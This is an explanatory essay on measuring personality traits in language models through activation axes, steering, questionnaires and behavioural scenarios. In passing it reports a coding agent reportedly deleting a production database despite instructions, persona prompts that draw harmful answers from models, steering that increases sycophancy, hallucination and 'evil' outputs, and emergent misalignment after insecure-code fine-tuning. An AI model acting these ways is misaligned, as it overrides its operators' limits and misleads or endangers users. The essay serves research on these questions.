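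The researchers also repeated the analysis with 240 traits, which brings it closer to the Big Five. It took four components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. In Gemma and Qwen, the first component ran from "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" to "mercurial" and "edgy", combining conscientiousness with low neuroticism. Llama's first component also included agreeableness, with "diplomatic" and "supportive" opposite "petty" and "bitter". The second component in Qwen and Llama contrasted literal, grounded traits with artistic, metaphorical ones, which is closer to a single Big Five trait, openness.

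These results don't rule out the Big Five. Lu and colleagues interpreted the components without rotating them, and the first unrotated component often combines several desirable traits. To test for the Big Five, they would have to rotate the components and compare their loadings with those found in humans.

### How the choice of roles shapes the components

Part of the assistant axis may come from the way the researchers sorted the answers. Gemma's 448 vectors came from 275 roles, so at least 173 roles had both a full performance and a partial one, in which the model still identified itself as an AI. The data therefore included many pairs that differed mainly in how much the model sounded like an assistant. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trait directions had no such pairs, yet their first component also had assistant-like traits at one end.

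The second component in Qwen and Llama depends more obviously on the list of personas. "Swarm", "hive" and "egregore" (a kind of group mind) are at its collective end, and a list of 275 human occupations would have had no personas at that end. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used a different set of personas, which varied in refusal, culture and typography, and found different components. The first reflected how much the persona constrained behaviour, the second reflected cultural identity, and the third contrasted emoji with capital letters. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete and may have missed some dimensions.

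The results also change with the language of the prompts. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed assistant axes for Qwen 3 32B in English and 30 other languages. The other axes' cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate runs in Swahili had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each other, so noise explains little of the Swahili result.

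Even with a fixed list of personas, further training can change the number of dimensions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures it with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is an eigenvalue. Four equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 4, while eigenvalues of 13, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.5, because one direction carries most of the variance. In a version of Qwen3 fine-tuned on insecure code, the ratio was lower than before, especially in the last layers. The fine-tuned model distinguished the same personas along fewer directions.

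### The Big Five beside failure modes

In a July 2026 audit, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi computed directions for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Nineteen were general traits, which included the Big Five, language-model failures such as sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), and stylistic traits such as sarcasm and long-windedness. The other 34 concerned therapy, teaching young children and working as an agent.

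The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model wrote. Gpt-oss-20b scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. A trait counted as natural if it averaged at least 70 without steering and steering raised it by no more than 10 points. It counted as steerable if it started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10. It counted as intractable if it started low and barely changed, or if the model wouldn't produce the examples needed to compute a direction.

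| Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| General (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Therapy (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| Teaching (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agent work (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The Big Five traits didn't all behave alike. In Qwen, the three natural traits in the general set seem to be agreeableness, conscientiousness and long-windedness, while neuroticism was among the traits that steering increased most. This pattern fits the socially desirable profile that many models show on questionnaires. Some personality traits that were easy to steer in Qwen were hard to steer in gpt-oss-20b. In both models, steering readily increased sycophancy, hallucination, exaggeration, sarcasm and rudeness.

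Some traits may count as natural because the questions elicit them. One humour question is "Tell me a joke", so any model that complies will look humorous. Gpt-oss-20b counted as naturally humorous, yet steering it towards humour lowered its humour score by 27 points, which is hard to explain if the direction represents humour. The questions about agent work describe a stalled task and ask how to proceed, so almost any sensible reply will sound resourceful. Zeng and colleagues also point out that gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers, and that they didn't compare their directions with random ones of the same length.

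A model may still have a trait that is hard to elicit from it. Gpt-oss-20b refused to give examples of "evil" answers, so the researchers took the direction for evil from a copy that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. Adding this direction to the original model raised its average evil score to as much as 62.

The directions for the general traits overlapped only slightly on average. Across all 171 pairs in Qwen, the mean cosine works out at about 0.10, although positive and negative values may partly cancel out. Steering towards two traits at once kept both strong in 64 pairs, weakened both in 40, and left one dominant in 67. The pairs that weakened each other had the highest average cosine, at 0.24, so a small overlap between two directions doesn't predict interference.

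The same data could show whether the Big Five covers the failure modes. If the five trait directions were at right angles to each other, the share of the sycophancy direction they account for would be the sum of their squared cosines with it. For example, cosines of 0.5 with agreeableness, 0.3 with extraversion and 0 with the rest would give 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, leaving about two thirds of the sycophancy direction outside the Big Five. The audit reports average cosines for groups of pairs, which are not enough for this calculation.

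### Characters in one model, not differences between models

In all these analyses, the rows are characters or traits within a single model. The strong agreement on the first component shows that the three models organise characters in much the same way, but not how their default assistants differ. All three assistants sit at the same end of that component.

Lu and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned Gemma's answers through the base version, which has no default character, and the first three components were similar, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. They infer that the base model already has these dimensions. But because the tuned model wrote the answers, the result mainly shows that both versions distinguish between the characters' answers in the same way.

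Activations from different models can't be compared directly, because each model has its own activation space. Lu and colleagues instead compared each model's default assistant with trait directions from the same model. Gemma's assistant was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to strategic, patient and diplomatic. Three models are far too few to find dimensions, but repeating this for 50 open models would produce the table needed to answer the default question, with one row per model and one column per trait.

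They would also have to average over many kinds of conversation. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or editing, and drifted away from it in conversations about the user's emotional problems or the model's own nature. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position. A single measurement therefore looks more like a passing state than a lasting trait, although some models might still be consistently closer to the assistant end than others.

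The axis may not always describe the model's own character either. In an experiment with one conversation, Beckmann and Butlin kept Qwen near the assistant end while it wrote its replies. The readings for the user's messages hardly changed, and Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the same direction to represent the user.

### What links a direction to behaviour

A component can explain a lot of the variance among characters without separating those that behave well from those that behave badly. The difference between poetic and plain language could easily account for more variance than willingness to help with a crime. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. In ordinary chats, the components from the role analysis explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. The researchers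 think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

The best evidence for the assistant axis comes from changing the activations and observing how the model behaves. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, compared with at most 4.5% when the questions were asked without the persona. Steering the activations towards the assistant end of the axis lowered the rate significantly.

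Capping the activations is a gentler intervention. It changes an activation only when its position along the axis falls below a threshold, and then raises it to that threshold. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

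They also tested whether position on the axis predicts behaviour without altering the activations. Qwen answered an innocent question in one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The axis is a useful predictor, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers, but most of the variation depends on other things, such as whether the role is an angel or a demon.

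Moving a model's activations along an axis is not in itself evidence that its behaviour has changed, so researchers also have to examine its answers. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which builds a similar axis, notes that adding any direction with a high cosine to the axis will shift the measured position along it, and uses random directions to estimate how large a shift to expect from geometry alone. Lu and colleagues examined the model's answers when steering along the assistant axis but did not do so for the later components, and they say that interpreting those properly would require steering experiments too.

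In one of their experiments, the axis affected several Big Five traits at once. They steered two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete the phrase "I would describe myself as". Both models used more words for agreeableness, such as "friendly" and "kind". Gemma also used fewer words for extraversion and neuroticism, and Llama used fewer for openness. Because base models have no default character, these self-descriptions show which human traits the models associate with the direction, not how agreeable or open any finished assistant is.

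## Whether trait scores predict what models do

A trait score is useful to someone choosing an assistant only if it helps predict how the assistant will behave. In most studies that tested this, models' self-descriptions predicted their behaviour badly. The reason is less clear, because a questionnaire can fail to predict behaviour even if the trait exists.

### Card games and moral dilemmas

To see how training changes self-reports, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, first gave the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered 27 times, with varying system prompts and temperatures. The tuned models reported more openness and agreeableness and less neuroticism. Openness separated the two groups best. With the other traits held constant, an increase of one standard deviation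 in openness multiplied the odds that a model was tuned by about 4.4. Extraversion and conscientiousness didn't differ reliably between the groups. The tuned models also answered more consistently, and their self-regulation scores were related to their Big Five scores much as they are in people.

The researchers then gave 12 tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology:

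- For risk-taking, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would win points and others would lose them.
- For social bias, it paired names typical of different social groups with good or bad words.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and stated its confidence twice. The researchers checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether the two statements agreed.
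- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

For most pairs of trait and task, research on people gave an expected direction for the association, such as extraverts tending to take more risks. In the models, about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and only 52% of those were in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. No trait or task had associations in the expected direction clearly more often than chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model that did, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction.

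However, Han and colleagues got the percentages for traits, tasks and models by fitting regressions to each model separately. A single model's scores vary only with the prompt, the temperature and the random choice of tokens. The regressions therefore test whether GPT-4o takes more risks under conditions where it also reports more extraversion, not whether models that report more extraversion take more risks than other models.

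Suppose 12 assistants have average agreeableness scores between 3.0 and 4.8, and the more agreeable ones are always more sycophantic. Each assistant's score varies randomly by about 0.1 from run to run. A separate regression for each assistant would get the direction of the relationship right about half the time, even though the average scores rank the assistants perfectly by sycophancy.

The researchers also pooled the models and again found few consistent associations, but 12 models are too few to detect weak ones. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people's self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait correlate at only about 0 to 0.20. If the true correlation across models were 0.10, a sample of 12 would show a correlation in the expected direction only about 62% of the time.

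Persona prompts gave a clearer result. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly increased their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. Giving them a persona with high self-regulation didn't reliably change how many cards they turned over. But Serapio-García and colleagues found that personas had large effects on social-media posts. Perhaps models can infer from "agreeable" what to write in a post, but not what to do when a user disagrees with them about a moral dilemma.

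### Replies to real queries

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, compared questionnaire answers with behaviour closer to ordinary use. They gave eight open models two questionnaires on the Big Five and two on Schwartz's values. They also used 520 replies to 104 real queries from the Value Portrait dataset, which tags a reply with agreeableness if its appeal to people was related to their own agreeableness.

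The researchers measured the log-probability each model assigned to each reply and averaged it over the replies tagged with each trait. They used these averages to rank the five traits for each model, then compared that ranking with the rankings from the model's questionnaires. The table shows the average rank correlations across the eight models.

| Rankings compared | Big Five traits | Schwartz's values |
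|---|---|---|
| Longer and shorter questionnaires | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Replies and longer questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Replies and shorter questionnaire | 0.11 | 0.28 |

For the longer Big Five questionnaire, the correlation with replies ranged from −0.50 to 0.90 across models. Each correlation is based on ranking only five traits, so figures this far apart can easily occur by chance. The averages are more informative and are clearly lower than the agreement between the two questionnaires.

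Song and colleagues think the questionnaires agree because their items reveal which trait they measure. An item about having "a forgiving nature" is easy to link to agreeableness, but one of the replies tagged with that trait is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. When the researchers asked models whether an item measured a given trait, the average F1 score (1 means no false alarms or misses) was 0.84 for the longer Big Five questionnaire and 0.10 for the tagged replies. A model that recognises the agreeableness items can give them all the same desirable answer, however it behaves elsewhere.

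The answers fit this explanation. On the longer questionnaire, an item's trait accounted for an average of 49% of the variance in a model's answers. It accounted for only about 2% of the variance in the replies, no more than random tags would.

But people can also tell what an item about forgiveness measures, and their answers still partly predict what they do. To show that recognition causes the consistency, researchers would have to disguise the items and check whether the consistency disappears.

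The tags on the replies may also be unreliable. A reply received a trait tag if its correlation with that trait across 46 raters was above 0.3 or below −0.3. If the replies were unrelated to the traits, about 4% of the correlations would still pass by chance, producing about 110 tags across 520 replies and five traits. Only 227 replies received a trait tag, so up to about half of them could have been tagged by chance, and a model can't recognise a trait that isn't in the reply. Some tags also mark replies that agreeable people rejected. The published formula averages these with the replies that agreeable people favoured, unless the researchers separated them earlier.

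The study is therefore good evidence that two questionnaires can agree without predicting a model's replies, but weaker evidence that the replies have no trait structure. It also ranks traits within each model, so it doesn't test whether the model with the highest questionnaire score for agreeableness writes more agreeable replies than the others.

### Choices in 3,200 scenarios

Liu and colleagues wrote scenarios that a model can respond to without describing itself. In one, six bags of groceries are mixed up on the kitchen counter and floor, and the model chooses between sorting them now and leaving them until it needs something. The researchers tried to make both options sensible so that neither was obviously the desirable answer. Each of the 20 patterns had 40 scenarios in each of four settings: first-person choices, everyday advice, advice about a task, and the task itself.

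The 20 patterns all come from instruments designed for people. Three belong to conscientiousness, four to honesty-humility, five to risk-taking, five to impulsiveness and three to giving way to other people. The other four Big Five traits are missing. The researchers did not derive the patterns by factor analysis, and some may not be distinct. For example, yielding to pressure, obeying instructions and seeking approval all have the same opposite in the specifications, acting from one's own judgement. Nine models are too few to find out how many dimensions the patterns form.

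Questionnaire scores for the same patterns differed from the models' choices by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The largest average gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset. Models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in their choices.

A questionnaire can predict behaviour well even when its scores and the behaviour differ by many percentage points. Suppose three assistants rate their organisation at 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 on a five-point scale, which converts to 50%, 62.5% and 75%. They choose the organised option in 70%, 85% and 100% of scenarios. The average gap is 22.5 points, yet the self-ratings predict the choices perfectly. Calculating a correlation across models for each pattern would be a better test.

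The choices were repeatable within a setting, with an average split-half correlation of 0.933. Profiles from different settings correlated at 0.76 on average, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97. The two advice settings agreed best, at 0.89.

These correlations partly reflect what the models have in common. If every model avoids ethical risks and stays modest, their profiles will be stable and nearly identical. Subtracting the models' average profile before calculating the correlations would show how stable the differences between models are.

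For a typical model and pattern, the highest and lowest rates across the four settings were 23.4 points apart. Part of this gap comes from chance in which scenarios were sampled. If a model's true rate were 20% in every setting, samples of 40 scenarios would still produce a range of about 13 points on average. The setting probably matters, as the lower correlations suggest, but less than the 23.4-point gap implies.

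### Changing choices from inside the model

Liu and colleagues also tested whether altering a model's activations would change these choices. For each pattern, they used a separate set of scenarios and wrote a rationale for each of the two options. They computed a direction from the difference in activations between the two kinds of rationale, then steered the model along that direction in new scenarios.

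Without steering, seven models chose the riskier or less controlled option 21.3% of the time overall. Steering one way raised this to 82.7%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 9.6%. The steering directions came from first-person scenarios, but they also worked when the models gave advice or carried out tasks. They would probably not have done so if they represented only how a model talks about itself.

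They also built directions from the final answers instead of the rationales. In the grocery scenario, both kinds of direction made Llama leave the bags unsorted. Its stated reason with the rationale direction was that this felt more spontaneous and flexible, and with the answer direction that it wasn't in the mood. The same choice can therefore reflect improvisation or apathy, so researchers who record only choices may treat the two as the same.

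Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, did something similar for all five traits in one 8-billion-parameter model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that distinguished high-trait from low-trait reactions to the same situation. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of 500 high reactions and 31 of 500 low ones, and the difference remained after they reworded the reactions.

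Strengthening or weakening a feature changed the advice the model gave in a separate set of situations. For extraversion, the share of high-trait choices rose from 45% to 66% in one direction and fell to 40% in the other. For openness, the share stayed close to 52%. In tests of interpersonal abilities, strengthening conscientiousness improved the model's handling of responsibility and teamwork, while strengthening extraversion improved its expressive skill but made it worse at managing details.

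Zhang and colleagues argue that these changes match findings about people. Some do, but the researchers also report that neuroticism improved the capacity for social warmth, which isn't an obvious prediction. Some matches are easy to find when there are many abilities to compare and a large literature on personality. The researchers also started from the Big Five, so they could not discover a different set of traits. Their results show that a representation of a human trait can affect decisions as well as descriptions, but one steered model can't show which traits distinguish unsteered assistants.

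### Self-descriptions and documented failures

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits. They placed the models in a six-dimensional space derived from people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. One dimension runs from fool to hero, and another from angel to demon. Most of the proprietary models described themselves as heroic and angelic. GPT-5's closest matches among the characters included Data, the android from *Star Trek*.

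The researchers contrast these flattering self-ratings with real failures. Nearly every model rated itself as knowledgeable, but lawyers have submitted court filings containing cases that chatbots invented. Models also rated themselves as careful, but in April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude reportedly deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to run destructive commands.

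Such incidents show that a model can describe itself favourably and still behave badly. Prama and colleagues did not measure failures in each of the 22 models, so the incidents don't show whether self-ratings predict behaviour. A model that rates itself 90 for carefulness might still delete fewer databases than one that rates itself 60.

Some of the self-ratings may not be self-descriptions. The researchers checked whether related traits went together in each model's ratings as they do in ratings of fictional characters. The correlation between actual and predicted ratings was at least 0.76 for the proprietary models. It was only 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.03 for Qwen3 32B, compared with 0.30 for the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers attribute the weak profiles of open models to differences in alignment training, but when a capable model's ratings are close to random, a problem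 with the answer format seems at least as likely.

### What poor prediction counts against

When a Big Five questionnaire fails to predict how language models behave, the Big Five may be the wrong dimensions for them, the models may describe themselves inaccurately, or they may have no stable traits to describe.

The evidence gives little reason to blame the Big Five in particular for poor prediction. Song and colleagues found that questionnaires on values predicted behaviour little better than those on personality. Liu and colleagues found the largest gap between self-report and behaviour for a kind of impulsiveness, and Contreras found a gap even with items written for language models. The Big Five could still be the wrong dimensions, but these studies would probably have found poor prediction either way.

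Han and colleagues favour the explanation that models lack stable traits, arguing that they have no "consistent internal states" and that their behaviour depends more on the prompt. But a model can behave consistently and describe itself wrongly, and the repeatable choices in the scenarios suggest that this often happens. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence of consistency. It infers a single hidden belief from a model's actions and uses it to predict other actions. For highly capable models, this belief explained 60% to 90% of the variance and could also predict actions in a domain left out of the fitting. These models were not acting at random, although a belief about a situation isn't a personality trait.

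The best-supported explanation is that models' self-reports are poor evidence of their behaviour. But behaviour on a single task is also hard to predict from a trait score. In people, Big Five scores predict outcomes such as divorce and success at work, which depend on thousands of separate actions. If a score correlates at 0.15 with each of 30 behaviours, and those behaviours correlate at 0.10 with one another, the score will correlate at 0.42 with their average. Questionnaires might therefore predict a model's general conduct better than its behaviour on a single task, such as how many cards it turns over.

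Researchers could separate the explanations by having people rate each model's Big Five traits from transcripts of its behaviour. If those ratings predicted how the model behaved on new tasks and its self-ratings didn't, the problem would be with self-report. If neither set of ratings predicted its behaviour but its past behaviour did, the Big Five would be missing something important. If even past behaviour in similar situations failed to predict what the model did next, it would be doubtful that the model has stable traits.

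### A factor analysis of behaviour

None of this establishes which dimensions best describe how models differ. Researchers would have to run a factor analysis directly on behaviour, without using trait adjectives or self-ratings, to find that out.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) measures what models do at each step when they work as agents, and how they write, and reports six factors. Planful models state what they will do next at almost every step. Deliberate models analyse what they have just observed before acting. Talkative models write in full sentences, and absolutist models use many words such as "never" and "always". GPT-4o was among the most talkative models, and the GPT-5 Codex models were among the least.

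Planfulness resembles conscientiousness, but the name "talkative" is misleading to anyone who knows the Big Five, because that factor measures sentence form rather than length or sociability. The study also analysed actions and language separately, so no factor could combine a way of working with a way of writing, even if the two go together across models. Agent work offers few chances to see how a model comforts someone or responds to flattery.

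A fuller study would need a much broader sample of tasks, which researchers could draw from records of ordinary use, including editing, coding, advice, teaching and casual conversation, instead of writing them to match a list of traits. They should measure habits that users notice, such as refusing harmless requests, abandoning correct answers and adding disclaimers, along with behaviour that the Big Five would predict, such as warmth and thoroughness. Each habit should be measured in several unrelated tasks, because a factor might otherwise reflect the format of one task. Each measure should also be scored on its own set of replies.

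Ability would need separate treatment. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten benchmarks across 156 models and found a single general factor that explained 75% of the variance. An earlier study reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. If inventing facts and ignoring instructions each correlate at −0.6 with ability, they will correlate at 0.36 with each other for that reason alone. A researcher might mistake this correlation for a trait of carelessness. Running the analysis with and without an adjustment for ability would show which factors depend on ability.

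The researchers should also decide before the analysis which evidence to hold back. They could derive factors from 20 kinds of task, then test whether a model's factor scores predict its behaviour on ten others. Holding back all the models from some developers would also test whether the factors apply to new model families. The factors should predict behaviour better than ability alone does. They should also do better than Big Five ratings from people who have read the same transcripts, since there would otherwise be little reason to replace the Big Five.

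Finding enough unrelated models would be the hardest part. With 120 default assistants, 30 kinds of task and 50 attempts at each, the study would need 180,000 replies, which is practical. But many of those assistants would share developers and training data. The 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested came from only 49 families. If each family counts as one independent subject, the correlation between two unrelated habits can easily reach 0.28 by chance. A study of that size could find a few large dimensions but probably couldn't determine whether there were five or seven.
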